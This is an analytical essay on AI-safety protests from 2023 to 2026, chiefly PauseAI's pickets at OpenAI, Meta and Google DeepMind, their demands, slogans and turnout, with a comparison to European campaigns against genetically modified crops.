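The San Francisco marches of 2026 were of a similar size. About 200 people came to one in March. The group Stop the AI Race organised another on 11 July, past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reports of its size range from 100 to 400. Sloan, who walked in it, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Stop AI march*, and a more precise estimate is probably not possible. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* gives a figure of about 200, but this is an organiser's forecast from four days before the march, so it shouldn't count as a report of turnout.

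The London march was about fifteen times as large as the protest of 20 people outside the ministry in May 2024, less than two years earlier. PauseAI's own support did not necessarily grow that much, because Pull the Plug and other groups brought people with different concerns. Transformer's reporter met illustrators who thought AI was stealing their work, and many people worried about data centres and their water use. In San Francisco, Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half of the participants in July would come from AI safety circles and half from groups opposed to data centres.

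The March protesters seem to have been more like PauseAI's natural supporters. A speaker at what was probably that march wrote in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most of the crowd thought AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone, and that people with that view had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. The speaker was unsure why they came this time but suggested timing and branding. If the speaker is right about who stayed away, the small crowds of 2023 and 2024 were a poor measure of how many people agreed with PauseAI, even within the community that had supplied most of its protesters.

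### The five-week claim

PauseAI has suggested that its protests got results early, when they were smallest. PauseAI wrote on its Seoul summit page that its primary goal had been to convince one government to organise a summit, and that the British government announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest".

The five-week interval is wrong. The earliest protest on PauseAI's list began on 19 May 2023, 19 days before the government's announcement on 7 June. The Brussels protest, which PauseAI elsewhere calls its first, came only 15 days before the announcement. The list has no protest as early as 3 May, five weeks before the announcement. The page's writer may have counted from the start of the campaign or misremembered.

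A reader could easily conclude that the protest caused the summit, though PauseAI didn't say so outright. The correct dates make this less plausible. The government would have had to notice two men at a stall in King's Cross, or five people in Brussels, and decide within three weeks to host an international meeting. It had much more prominent warnings to respond to. The Pause letter had come out in March, and in May hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The order of these events can't show which of them mattered, or whether the government had begun planning before any of them.

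Evidence of influence would have to come from inside the government, for example from an official who remembered the protests coming up when ministers discussed the summit. PauseAI cites no such evidence. The argument from timing would also imply that bigger protests get worse results, a conclusion nobody at PauseAI would draw. The protest of 21 October was far larger than any in May, and the summit that followed it produced a declaration signed by 28 countries but no treaty or pause.

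## From a general pause to demands on particular labs

### The protest at Meta

The first protest aimed specifically at one company's policy took place on Friday 29 September 2023, when Holly Elmore led a demonstration outside Meta's office at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco. PauseAI did not count it as one of its own protests. The press release in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) named Elmore as the organiser and described the protesters as "concerned citizens". She had not yet set up PauseAI US, and *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* describes her as an "independent AI Pause organizer". In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she put the turnout at 25, which is higher than any known count for a PauseAI protest up to then.

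The protesters objected to Meta's policy of releasing its models' weights, the parameters a model learns in training. OpenAI and Google kept their weights private and let customers use the models only through an API, which sends requests to the company's computers and returns the answers. This let the companies filter both. Meta let people download Llama 2, its newest model, and anyone with the weights could undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests. Meta had also released a base version without this training. Meta could not recall either version if people later found it unsafe, so Elmore called the policy "irreversible proliferation".

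Meta had offered its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and within weeks somebody leaked the weights online, according to the IEEE Spectrum report in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*. Supporters of open release argued that people could trust AI only if companies developed it in the open. Elmore wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft, so that a company would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

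The protesters asked Meta to stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and take responsibility for any harm its AI caused. Only the first request was precise enough to check. Meta could have met it and kept training larger models. A ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would still have allowed Meta to release Llama 2, which was less capable. A person could therefore support the demand on Meta without supporting a pause, and at least one did. In a comment on *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, the notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he intended to come despite being "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". He was worried that terrorists would eventually use models like Meta's.

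Other readers questioned the choice of Meta. One thought it lagged behind three companies racing to build AGI and had not yet done enough to deserve a protest. Another pointed out that most people see giving a model away as virtuous, so protesting against it could make the companies with more advanced, private models look better by comparison, which would be awkward for campaigners who want all of them to stop.

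People also argued about the notice's claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". A critic said that Llama 2 was far less dangerous than the models that worried most AI safety researchers, and that false alarms would discredit later warnings. Someone who had worked in animal advocacy replied that the public would not notice the difference between an unsafe model and an unsafe policy. Meta's employees would notice, though, and Elmore had timed the protest for the end of the working day so that protesters could speak to them. She did remove a passage accusing Meta of not being truly open source, which was confusing because the protesters wanted Meta to be less open.

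These arguments seem to have discouraged the organiser from company campaigns for a while. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the notice, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, the organiser (almost certainly Elmore) called the protest "kind of an experiment" and said the point about weights was harder to get across than expected. People can agree on a pause for many different reasons, whereas the objection to releasing weights takes a lot of explaining. The organiser planned to focus the next several events on the pause, "a message much better suited to advocacy", and the protest of 21 October did so.

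### Why OpenAI was next

Elmore returned to protesting outside a company, this time OpenAI, partly because the conflict there would be clearer than at her October protest. Journalists had been far more interested in the Meta protest than she expected, and less interested in the October one. She told The Inside View that the Meta protest might simply have been a novelty, but also that people could follow the story more easily when protesters stood outside a building and wanted the company inside to stop doing something. The October protest, held in a San Francisco park about a summit in another country, had no such obvious conflict. She thought it had also helped that some reporters had their own grievances against Meta.

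At first she did not plan to make any demands specific to OpenAI. She thought she had put too much work into tying her earlier protests to the news, and wanted simpler events that people could join without a briefing. Her message would have been that OpenAI was the leading developer and that AI development should pause. The San Francisco organisers had made much the same case in May 2023, but had also complained about plugins.

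According to PauseAI's announcement of the protest, on 10 January 2024 OpenAI deleted from its usage policy a ban on using its models for "military and warfare". It did not announce the change. A week later, Time reported that OpenAI would take on the Pentagon as a client.

In the interview, Elmore was still unsure what to ask for. She said she usually made a specific request but found it "very performative", because she knew the company would refuse. Such requests made her look reasonable but had never brought in a recruit or got her into a newspaper. A listener named Max suggested asking OpenAI to roll back its involvement with the Pentagon, and she called this a great suggestion. This exchange may have produced the main lab-specific demand of the picketing period, although she had already decided to lead the press release with the military story.

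The day after the protest, Elmore explained her thinking on the two demands in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*. The "small ask", to reverse the policy change, was meant to give the press something topical. The "big ask" was always "Pause AI", and she expected most onlookers to learn nothing else about the message. This is the best evidence on whether PauseAI's message shifted, because it comes from the person who chose the demands. She had begun planning a general protest about six weeks ahead and added the Pentagon issue later.

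### The protest of 12 February 2024

PauseAI US and No AGI held the protest outside OpenAI's headquarters from 4.30pm on a Monday. Elmore had chosen that time so they could speak to employees leaving work. VentureBeat reported that the protesters pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to quit their work on advanced AI. PauseAI also announced a protest in Britain for the same day but had not yet chosen a location.

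Elmore wanted employees who disliked the military work to know that they could resign or push for change from within. She also hoped to put people off joining. She thought some people she knew at OpenAI would never have taken the job if it had carried a social stigma, and that a small group might be able to create some stigma by turning up outside the office often enough.

Her interviewer doubted this, because OpenAI's staff had rallied behind Sam Altman when the board tried to fire him in November 2023. He thought protesters might only anger them. Elmore conceded that her disapproval would not outweigh the pay and the pleasure of working there, but she thought it might affect marginal cases. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have checked whether it happened.

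Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe", and that she would also be very happy if OpenAI ended its relationship with the military. PauseAI's announcement demanded that OpenAI drop the Pentagon as a client and take no military clients, but it began with the danger of AI smarter than humans and used Altman's words to argue for a pause. Altman had said that it would be time to brake if models were improving "in ways that we don't fully understand". In another interview, he had described predicting the next model's capabilities as a "fun guessing game" for his employees. PauseAI concluded that his condition was already met.

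This is a fair use of Altman's words, since he set a low bar by saying "fully". But PauseAI went too far when it wrote that OpenAI did not understand how its models improve. A developer who cannot predict what the next model will be able to do may still understand a good deal about why larger models perform better.

No AGI agreed to the demands but had a different goal. Its founder, Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded the more disruptive group Stop AI, told VentureBeat that nobody should build AGI. He preferred whole brain emulation, the reproduction of a human brain on a computer, because it would keep human thought at the centre of intelligence. He also worried about what he called the psychological threat, that if AGI did everything for everyone, people would lose their jobs and with them much of the meaning in their lives.

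PauseAI made this argument in the joint announcement, quoting OpenAI's charter to show that the company was aiming for systems that "outperform humans at all economically valuable work". Proof that AGI would not cause a disaster would have been enough for PauseAI to allow it, but not for Kirchner, who believed people would lose meaning even if AGI did exactly what they asked.

### From a deleted rule to outside regulation

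The organisers connected the Pentagon to the pause with an argument about trust, which runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI had a written rule against military use of its models.
2. It deleted the rule without an announcement, and within days the press reported that it had a military client.
3. OpenAI therefore changes its ethical and safety limits when they become inconvenient.
4. A company that does this cannot be trusted to limit itself.
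5. Somebody outside the company must therefore set the limits and enforce them.

The deletion and the report of a Pentagon contract are not in dispute. The claim about convenience is an inference from their timing. A more innocent explanation is that the old rule was too broad, since a blanket ban on military use would also exclude work that few people object to, such as protecting software from hackers. OpenAI could have said so when it changed the rule, and its failure to do so made the claim about convenience more believable.

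One deleted rule is also weak evidence of how a company generally behaves. Elmore gave VentureBeat a second example. She said that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and that in November it turned out it couldn't. She asked what the policies were for if they did not restrict OpenAI, and said that "self governance is not enough for these companies".

Her question leads to a stronger argument that does not depend on OpenAI's motives. If a company can delete a rule overnight, the rule doesn't bind it, however good the reason for deleting it. The same is true of every lab's voluntary policies, including those on testing dangerous models. OpenAI's conduct over the Pentagon is then just a convenient example, and the organisers could have made the same argument about a company that had never broken a promise.

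The same reasoning weakens the case for the small demand. If OpenAI had dropped the Pentagon as a client and promised to take no more military clients, it could have quietly withdrawn that promise like its earlier ones, whereas a law would have been harder to undo. Elmore probably saw this, since she thought of the demand mainly as a way to interest the press.

The argument also supports only regulation, which The Decoder reported both groups called for. Regulators could still let a lab train larger models as long as it passed their tests. To justify a pause, PauseAI must also claim that nobody yet knows how to make such models safe, and the Pentagon contract has no bearing on that. Max argued more modestly in the interview that if nobody objected to this change, OpenAI would conclude that it could go a little further next time.

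### What OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon

The organisers knew very little about the contract. Elmore said in the interview that she did not know what the relationship was. When asked whether it was risky to protest on so little information, she replied that OpenAI deliberately kept people from finding out.

One of the protesters thought she had misled people. Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, wrote that OpenAI was only working on open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and talking to the Pentagon about preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI still prohibited customers from using its services to harm people. Neither the announcement nor the press release mentioned any of this, and many of the protesters did not know it. Samin also argued that OpenAI did not need to change its public policy to do something sinister,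 because it could have signed a separate agreement with the Pentagon.

Elmore's reply was mostly about a different mistake. While drafting the press release, she had written that OpenAI changed its charter, the founding statement of its mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She had also repeated the error aloud, including in the interview. When she noticed, she spent hours correcting it, marked the corrections with an asterisk and told the protesters in their group chat. She wrote that changing the charter would have been much more serious, and that she was still doing the media work almost alone. She saw no reason to cancel the protest, because it had never depended on the military story.

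The mistake about the charter looks honest, and she handled it well. Leaving out the nature of the Pentagon work is harder to defend. Max had told her in the interview that it was supposed to be cybersecurity, and a passer-by who reads "Stop working with the Pentagon!" is likely to imagine weapons. She could have mentioned cybersecurity without weakening her best argument, which was about how easily OpenAI could change its rules.

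Max's prediction looks better two years on. In March 2026 protesters returned to OpenAI's headquarters over a new contract with the Pentagon, which by then called itself the Department of War. Local News Matters (2026) quoted Altman as saying the agreement ruled out mass surveillance within the United States and kept humans responsible for any use of force, even by autonomous weapons. A protester, Niki Dupuis, said she had seen nothing to convince her that OpenAI's limits were as strict as those Anthropic had insisted on. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a small crowd chanting against a "robot war" and a surveillance state while people who were probably employees avoided eye contact. OpenAI had moved a long way from its blanket ban of 2023. It might have done so whatever happened in 2024, but by 2026 people who had dismissed the complaint because the first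 contract was harmless had less reason to be confident.

### Anthropic

No known account from PauseAI, PauseAI US or the press describes a picket at Anthropic in 2023 or 2024. The earliest well-documented protest there began on 1 September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter started a hunger strike outside the company's Howard Street office. He took only electrolytes and vitamins, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025), and two other men went on hunger strike the same month. Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI but by then belonged to Stop AI. Futurism reported that his strike lasted 30 days, and that in March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

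A small picket could have gone unrecorded, as the second session at DeepMind in May 2023 almost did. But Elmore publicised her protests widely, and a protest at Anthropic would have drawn interest on the same forums where people argued over Meta and OpenAI.

The gap more likely arose because PauseAI could hold only a few protests a year and went to the company it considered the leader. Sympathy for Anthropic probably doesn't explain it. In an online discussion of what she saw as a lack of courage in effective altruism, Elmore complained bitterly about people who worked for Anthropic and accepted its chief executive's justifications for its actions. Any claim that PauseAI turned to demands on "the labs" in 2024 is based only on its demands on OpenAI.

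### The Google DeepMind protest of June 2025

PauseAI built a whole protest around one company's conduct only after the main period of picketing. On 30 June 2025 it returned to Google DeepMind in London and accused the company of breaking a promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at the Seoul summit. According to PauseAI (2025), Google had pledged to test its models rigorously, consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate" and be fully open about the process, including any government involvement.

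In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model, without a testing report. About a month later it published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. The card covered some internal evaluations but no external ones. Google later added a mention of "external testers" without saying who they were, and declined to answer when Fortune asked whether governments had been involved.

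PauseAI's case is stronger on openness than on testing. Google promised to consider outside results "as appropriate", which lets it decide when they are not, so the lack of an external evaluation is not clearly a breach. But Google had also promised to be open about who took part, and according to PauseAI it refused to say. PauseAI was more cautious about similar pledges that Google had made to the White House and in an international code of conduct, saying that Google appeared to have violated them "at least in spirit". In a statement to Foot, Google DeepMind did not address the accusation but said that it was committed to developing AI safely and continued to evolve its testing and reporting.

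PauseAI demanded that Google DeepMind:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
- state which government agencies and independent testers examine each model, and when.

The first demand would prevent a company that has promised a report on deployment from putting it off by calling a public release something else. Google could have met all three demands without delaying any training. PauseAI still described a moratorium as its "ultimate goal", but said it needed "one thing right now: basic accountability".

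PauseAI also admitted that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but it worried about the precedent. If a company could ignore its commitments while the risks were low, nobody could expect it to keep them when the stakes were higher and the competition fiercer. Elmore had reasoned about OpenAI in much the same way, but she concluded that companies needed outside regulation, while the London protesters asked Google to keep a voluntary promise. Their demand was more modest, and also easier to verify, because anyone can see whether a report exists.

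### Did the message shift?

The protests below are the ones that matter most to the claim.

| Protest | Complaint about one company | Demand on that company | General pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Opening its models to plugins | None of its own | Yes |
| Meta, September 2023 (not officially PauseAI) | Releasing weights | Stop releasing them | No |
| Several countries, October 2023 | None | None | Yes |
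| OpenAI, February 2024 | Deleting the ban on military use | Drop the Pentagon and take no military clients | Yes |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | None in the main demand | None known | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, June 2025 | Missing test reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Publish the reports and name the testers | As the "ultimate goal" |

The move from general to lab-specific demands does not look steady. The organisers were already criticising OpenAI's own decisions in May 2023, and PauseAI made general demands outside companies' offices both before and after June 2025. In May 2024, three months after the Pentagon protest, KQED found protesters at the same building calling for a general pause ahead of the Seoul summit. In February 2026, a march in London passed the offices of several AI companies, and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, summed up the different groups' demands there as "slow down",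 according to Transformer.

The occasion explains the demands better than the date does. The protesters asked governments for a pause when a summit was coming, and asked a company to stop when it had just done something they objected to. Six protests are too few to prove a pattern, and they had different organisers, but this explanation fits what Elmore said about needing a topical story for the press.

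A smaller change was that protesters began turning their complaints into requests that a company could grant or refuse. The organisers of May 2023 had not done this, but Elmore was doing it by 2024, and the London group did it more carefully in 2025. Although PauseAI did not get the treaty it wanted from Seoul, the summits helped, because the companies' written promises gave it something definite to hold Google to a year later.

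### Supporting a pause in principle

In October 2023, PauseAI asked companies to say openly that they supported a pause in principle. This was a general demand, but each company could meet it on its own. Stop the AI Race made a more exact version of it for the San Francisco march of July 2026. According to Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the march asked the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. A company could make this commitment without falling behind, because it would not have to stop until its rivals did. That answers the objection PauseAI's protests had faced since Brussels, that competition keeps any one company from stopping. Sloan said he would not have joined a march against AI in general, and he came largely because somebody could conceivably meet this demand.

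By then the Anthropic Institute had said, in a statement Sloan quotes, that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The institute said it would help to build ways for developers to verify that others had stopped. If these existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This was support in principle for a pause, which PauseAI had asked for in 2023, but it wasn't the commitment the marchers wanted, because an expectation is easier to abandon than a promise and the means of verification did not yet exist.

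In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. Altman said that he agreed and that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit the evaluators, ANI reported that month. Neither man endorsed the open-ended halt that PauseAI wanted.

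Crediting the pickets of 2023 and 2024 with any of this would be a mistake. More than two years had passed, AI had become far more capable, and much larger groups were marching. The Anthropic Institute's stated reason was that society and research on controlling AI needed time to keep up with the technology. Anthropic also made the more detailed statement on pausing, although there is no sign that anyone from PauseAI had picketed it in those years.

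## What the signs said and whom they addressed

### Signs, chants and handouts

Passers-by outside a lab would usually have learned the protesters' demands from signs or chants, not from PauseAI's website. Reporters and participants wrote down only a few of these. The table sorts the best-documented ones by their most likely intended audience. The last chant comes from a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*

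| Likely audience | Words | Protest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employees | "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience" | OpenAI, San Francisco, 13 May 2024 | KQED |
| Lab employees | "When in doubt, pause" | OpenAI, San Francisco, 13 May 2024 | KQED |
| Executives | "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all" | Microsoft, Brussels, 23 May 2023 | Samoylov |
| Passers-by and the press | "Careful Now" | Meta, San Francisco, 29 September 2023 | Elmore and colleagues |
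| Governments | "The human race is Russian roulette" | Science ministry, London, 13 May 2024 | Gordon |
| Governments | "Stop the race, it's not safe" | Science ministry, London, 13 May 2024 | Gordon |
| Governments | "Whose future? Our future" | Science ministry, London, 13 May 2024 | Gordon |
| Governments | "What do we want? Pause AI!" | Science ministry, London, 13 May 2024 | Slashdot, from Wired |

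Sorting the signs by intended audience involves some guesswork, because anyone at a protest can read every sign. KQED interpreted both signs at OpenAI as appeals to the company's engineers, but "When in doubt, pause" could equally have been addressed to a government minister.

The protesters needed two attempts at the chant reported in Wired. They first called for "Safe AI!" but hesitated over when they wanted it, and somebody suggested "Later?". After a huddle, they switched to "Pause AI!" and "Now!". The first version failed because the group wanted a pause immediately but safe AI only when somebody knew how to make it.

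For the DeepMind picket of May 2023, PauseAI suggested nearly 30 slogans, including "What if we can't pull the plug?", "Global AI treaty, now" and a question about whether AI would kill off humans as humans had killed off the Neanderthals. PauseAI marked one, a call for a global referendum, as more controversial. None of the slogans mentioned DeepMind or its staff, so the whole list would also have suited a protest outside a parliament. Nobody reported seeing any of them at King's Cross. According to Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, Miller and Stewart handed out their academic papers and brownies.

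Accounts differ on how well passers-by understood the message. Elmore told The Inside View that she was surprised after every event by how much people on the street already knew. She asked them what would happen if companies built something more intelligent than people without knowing how to control it, rather than insisting on extinction, and said most people saw the problem. A commenter who gave protesters practical tips online was less confident, and thought people might pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes.

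No recorded sign from 2023 or 2024 named an executive, though only OpenAI's leaders could have met the Pentagon demand. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, an online discussion, a critic described a video of protesters chanting that each of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral "sucks", and calling Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "reckless". The date of that protest is unclear. The critic at first remembered protesters calling executives evil, but withdrew this after someone pointed out that the video didn't show it. The critic still found the chants juvenile and unlikely to build the relationships that safety work needs.

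### Asking staff to resign

Protesters seem to have become blunter with lab employees between 2023 and 2024. In May 2023 the San Francisco organisers wrote that they respected "the people who work there", and the DeepMind picketers planned cooperative conversations with staff. In February 2024 VentureBeat reported that protesters were pleading with OpenAI's engineers to quit, and in May 2024 someone brought the sign about conscience.

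For the February protest, Elmore also planned to use a line that many OpenAI employees had posted in support of Altman when the board fired him: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." She wanted to repeat it tongue in cheek, to remind employees that the company depended on them and that they could leave. It is unknown whether anyone used the line that day.

There is very little evidence for a change in tone, only two announcements from 2023, one reporter's summary, one sign and an organiser's plans. Any difference could also be due to the change of organisers, or to people's tendency to write more politely in an announcement than on a placard. Elmore expected people at the February protest to bring their own signs and "put whatever they want on them", and if the same was true in May, the sign about conscience may have expressed only one person's view. The sign isn't necessarily disrespectful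 either, since appealing to someone's conscience assumes they have one. There is better evidence that protesters had begun to ask something of employees as individuals.

Elmore, who organised the best-known pickets, later hardened her tone, though in online comments rather than on picket signs. In the interview before the February protest, she said OpenAI's safety researchers had compromised themselves by rallying behind Altman, but she refused to name any of them. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, she posted the single word "Sellout" in November 2025 when Joe Carlsmith, a well-known researcher, announced that he was joining Anthropic. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira asked her whether campaigners should publicly shame people who join the labs, and described her as "done giving AI insiders the benefit of the doubt".

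### Tegmark's argument for public pressure

The DeepMind picketers took their reason for protesting at a lab from Max Tegmark, who had said the Pause letter was meant to help "idealistic tech executives" do what they felt was right. He argued that none of them could resist shareholders alone, and that a company that stopped while its rivals carried on would fall behind. Enough public pressure on the whole sector could let them all stop together.

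Executives probably did not want to stop. There was some evidence that they were worried, and PauseAI (2023) pointed out in June that nearly all the labs had backed the recent statement on the risk of extinction. But a frightened executive may want to go faster. Elmore's interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, suggested Altman might think that if OpenAI got far enough ahead, it could race to the edge of self-improving AI and then use its lead to make the system safe. An executive who thinks this way will refuse a pause until his company is well ahead.

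Elmore objected to any plan that relies on stopping at the right moment. She compared it to braking just before a cliff, and said that anyone who knew where the cliff was would already have solved much of the problem. Her objection is strong, but it doesn't show that executives have rejected such plans. If competition had been their only reason for continuing, they could still have supported a pause in principle, as PauseAI asked in October 2023. There is no sign that any did so at the time.

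Tegmark's point about competition was stronger, although Elmore's argument about countries could apply to companies too. When asked whether America should pause if China didn't, Elmore said it made no sense to build something deadly sooner because somebody else might build it later. She also thought the leader would have to slow down first to win the others' trust. A lab that believed its next model could kill everyone would have the same reason to stop alone. Stopping might only delay the disaster, and Elmore accepted that a pause in one country would not be a complete solution either.

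The picketers found it harder to press the whole sector, because a protest outside one office mostly presses one company, and two men with a stall could hardly cover every office. A march past several labs is closer to what Tegmark described. In February 2026 protesters walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta to ask the chief executives to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI called the first step towards binding international regulation.

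Even if every lab agreed to stop, any of them could start again, and a new company would not be bound by the agreement. Only governments can hold all of them to a pause. Elmore accepted this, telling The Inside View that a pause "pretty much has to be government". While protesters stood outside OpenAI in May 2024, Meindertsma told KQED in a statement that the 22 people in the room in Seoul were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race".

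The best reply is that a picket can influence governments through the public. Elmore had found that reporters followed a dispute with a company more easily than a request to a summit, so an office could be a good place to protest even if nobody inside could grant the main demand. Unlike Tegmark's argument, this one does not depend on the executives being idealistic.

### Small crowds and offended allies

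Elmore said many people in technology felt strongly that a small protest could make a cause look weak, and that an empty-looking room would end a campaign before it started. She thought they were clearly wrong, because everything she had organised had begun small and grown. By early 2024, though, she had "reached a plateau in numbers" and was looking for ways to do more with fewer people, such as holding protests in close succession. She even thought a single person outside OpenAI might have some effect by staying long enough.

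Elmore's interviewer doubted that even hundreds of protesters would trouble OpenAI's employees if millions of people online cheered for their chief executive. She answered that most of the public were not on Twitter, and that she mainly wanted to reach ordinary people, including older people and Republicans. She also conceded that employees would probably feel less pressure from her older volunteers than from people in their own circles. Protesters who could embarrass an engineer might therefore be poorly suited to impressing a senator. Most of the October 2023 protesters came from communities close to the labs, which made them better suited to putting pressure on employees.

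The protesters also had more to lose because they were close to the labs. People told Elmore privately that her confrontational approach could hurt organisations that needed good relations with AI companies. Some wanted her to wait for a warning shot, an accident serious enough to alarm the public but not to end everything. She replied that movements that look spontaneous usually rely on networks organisers built beforehand, and that the first warning might come too late.

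She was less worried about offending safety researchers inside the labs. She thought they were not pursuing a strategy that would make AI safe, so the world would lose little if they left. This answers the objection only if she is right about their work. If their work does reduce the danger, persuading them to resign could leave a lab with the same ambitions and fewer people to check them.

In her dialogue with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, Elmore said fear for job prospects was probably the biggest obstacle to advocacy, because people expected the labs to dislike protests. One of the other speakers called this "straightforward cowardice", but allowed that someone might have a case for keeping quiet to stay involved in discussions.

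### Elmore and Miles on what a sign can say

Elmore argues more broadly that protesting shows people are serious. She told Miles that anyone who sees a protest immediately understands that the protesters find something unacceptable, which a blog post weighing pros and cons might not convey. People also assume they would be out on the streets if they knew of a threat to the whole world. The lack of protests had long made Elmore herself unsure how committed the AI safety community was. She later told The Inside View that outsiders were confused that people who feared AI worked so closely with AI companies, and asked listeners to imagine climate activists dating oil executives.

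Miles carried the "Careful Now" sign partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on one. The same words appear on a placard in the sitcom Father Ted, which may have been another reason. He thought a given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, so shouting for it felt almost dishonest. Typical protesters seemed overconfident to him because they yelled slogans too simple to be true.

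Elmore replied that a slogan can be less specific without being false. She thought people who read "Pause AI" conclude that AI is dangerous and that they can support a solution that doesn't involve building it, and don't take the slogan as a detailed plan. One speaker jokingly proposed "PauseAI: but not sure", and more seriously "Pause Frontier AI" or "Pause God-like AI". Elmore quite liked the last one but worried that extra words would confuse people who had basically understood the message.

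Miles worried that people might take "Pause AI" to mean all AI, including narrow systems that save lives. PauseAI's proposal exempts such systems, but when Miles raised the point, Elmore said she thought she did mean pausing development and deployment, because developers should have to prove their systems safe before going ahead. A few months later she defined a pause as covering only AI more advanced than existing systems. The slogan was vague enough to fit both positions, which is useful for gathering a crowd but leaves lawmakers unsure which policy the protesters want.

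They also disagreed about how many complaints to make. Miles thought that if protesters made three, their opponents would answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore thought this was true of a debate but wasn't sure about a campaign. Her experience at Meta gave her some reason to be careful even with one complaint. She thought "don't share your model weights" was simple, but somebody on Twitter implied that it was racist, taking her to mean that foreign companies could not build equally powerful models.

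In the comments on the dialogue by Elmore and colleagues, one reader warned that simplified messages would reduce support for the movement among machine learning engineers and encourage politicians to respond with empty gestures. Another replied that nobody could control policy precisely anyway, and that pushing it in roughly the right direction might be enough, because slowing AI down is much easier than speeding it up.

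By the end Miles still didn't want to organise protests, but he wanted somebody to. He had accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but not that campaigning for one would improve matters. People can be completely serious about a policy that backfires, so Elmore's case about seriousness doesn't settle that question.

### The comparison with genetically modified crops

Miles also suspected that activists mostly succeed when technology has already made a change cheap. Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops tests this idea, because campaigners there held back a new and profitable technology. In 2023 a researcher who had joined several AI protests compared GM crops with AI for a summer project. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours reading about the history of GM crops and surveyed six expert historians. The researcher was less confident in the lessons for AI, which came from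 about ten more hours of reading about social movements.

The researcher looked for the conditions that had helped the European campaigners and asked which ones AI protesters shared. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. The rise coincided with the mad cow disease crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which was logically relevant to the crops' safety. The campaigners had allies in several governments, and individual countries could ban crops that the European Union had approved. From 1999 to 2002, Europe had a de facto moratorium on new approvals.

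AI protesters also had a worried public, but the researcher found no governing party that wanted a pause. The researcher concluded that protests would struggle to bring one about in the short term, though it was possible.

The comparison with protests against genetically modified crops suggests that small crowds can attract news coverage. The researcher found no protests of tens of thousands of people against the crops in the late 1990s. Small groups got into the news by occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes, or by protesting naked at a food summit. PauseAI had ruled out such stunts at its pickets. The researcher's example from AI was a small protest at University College London in May 2023, which many news outlets covered because Altman was speaking there. The picket at DeepMind five days earlier had attracted one local reporter, so timing and a famous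 opponent probably mattered more than the number of protesters.

Supermarkets are the closest parallel to Tegmark's argument. Friends of the Earth campaigned against shops that sold modified food. The British chain Iceland stopped selling it in March 1998, and other large European chains followed a year later. Pressure on individual companies spread through the sector. But a supermarket loses little by dropping an ingredient that its customers distrust, while a lab that stops training gives up its next product. The researcher added that people could not easily boycott something with so many uses, and that labs were not then chasing short-term profit; OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022. Campaigns against companies were therefore unlikely to stop AI development, but they might win better safety policies.

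The researcher advised protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, such as the hypocrisy of executives who admit the danger and carry on. This is nearly the opposite of Tegmark's appeal to their good hearts. It could also offend the protesters' friends inside the AI companies, a risk the earlier campaigners did not face because they had no friends inside Monsanto.

The researcher studied a single case, chosen partly because the campaign had succeeded, so it cannot show how often such campaigns work. It also cannot separate the effect of the protests from that of mad cow disease. Countries could reject the crops without a treaty, and the crops had little military importance, whereas AI protesters want an agreement between rival powers. The protesters against the crops were serious and successful, but they were probably wrong about the danger. A reader objected that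 most experts now think Europe regulated the crops too strictly, and the researcher agreed.

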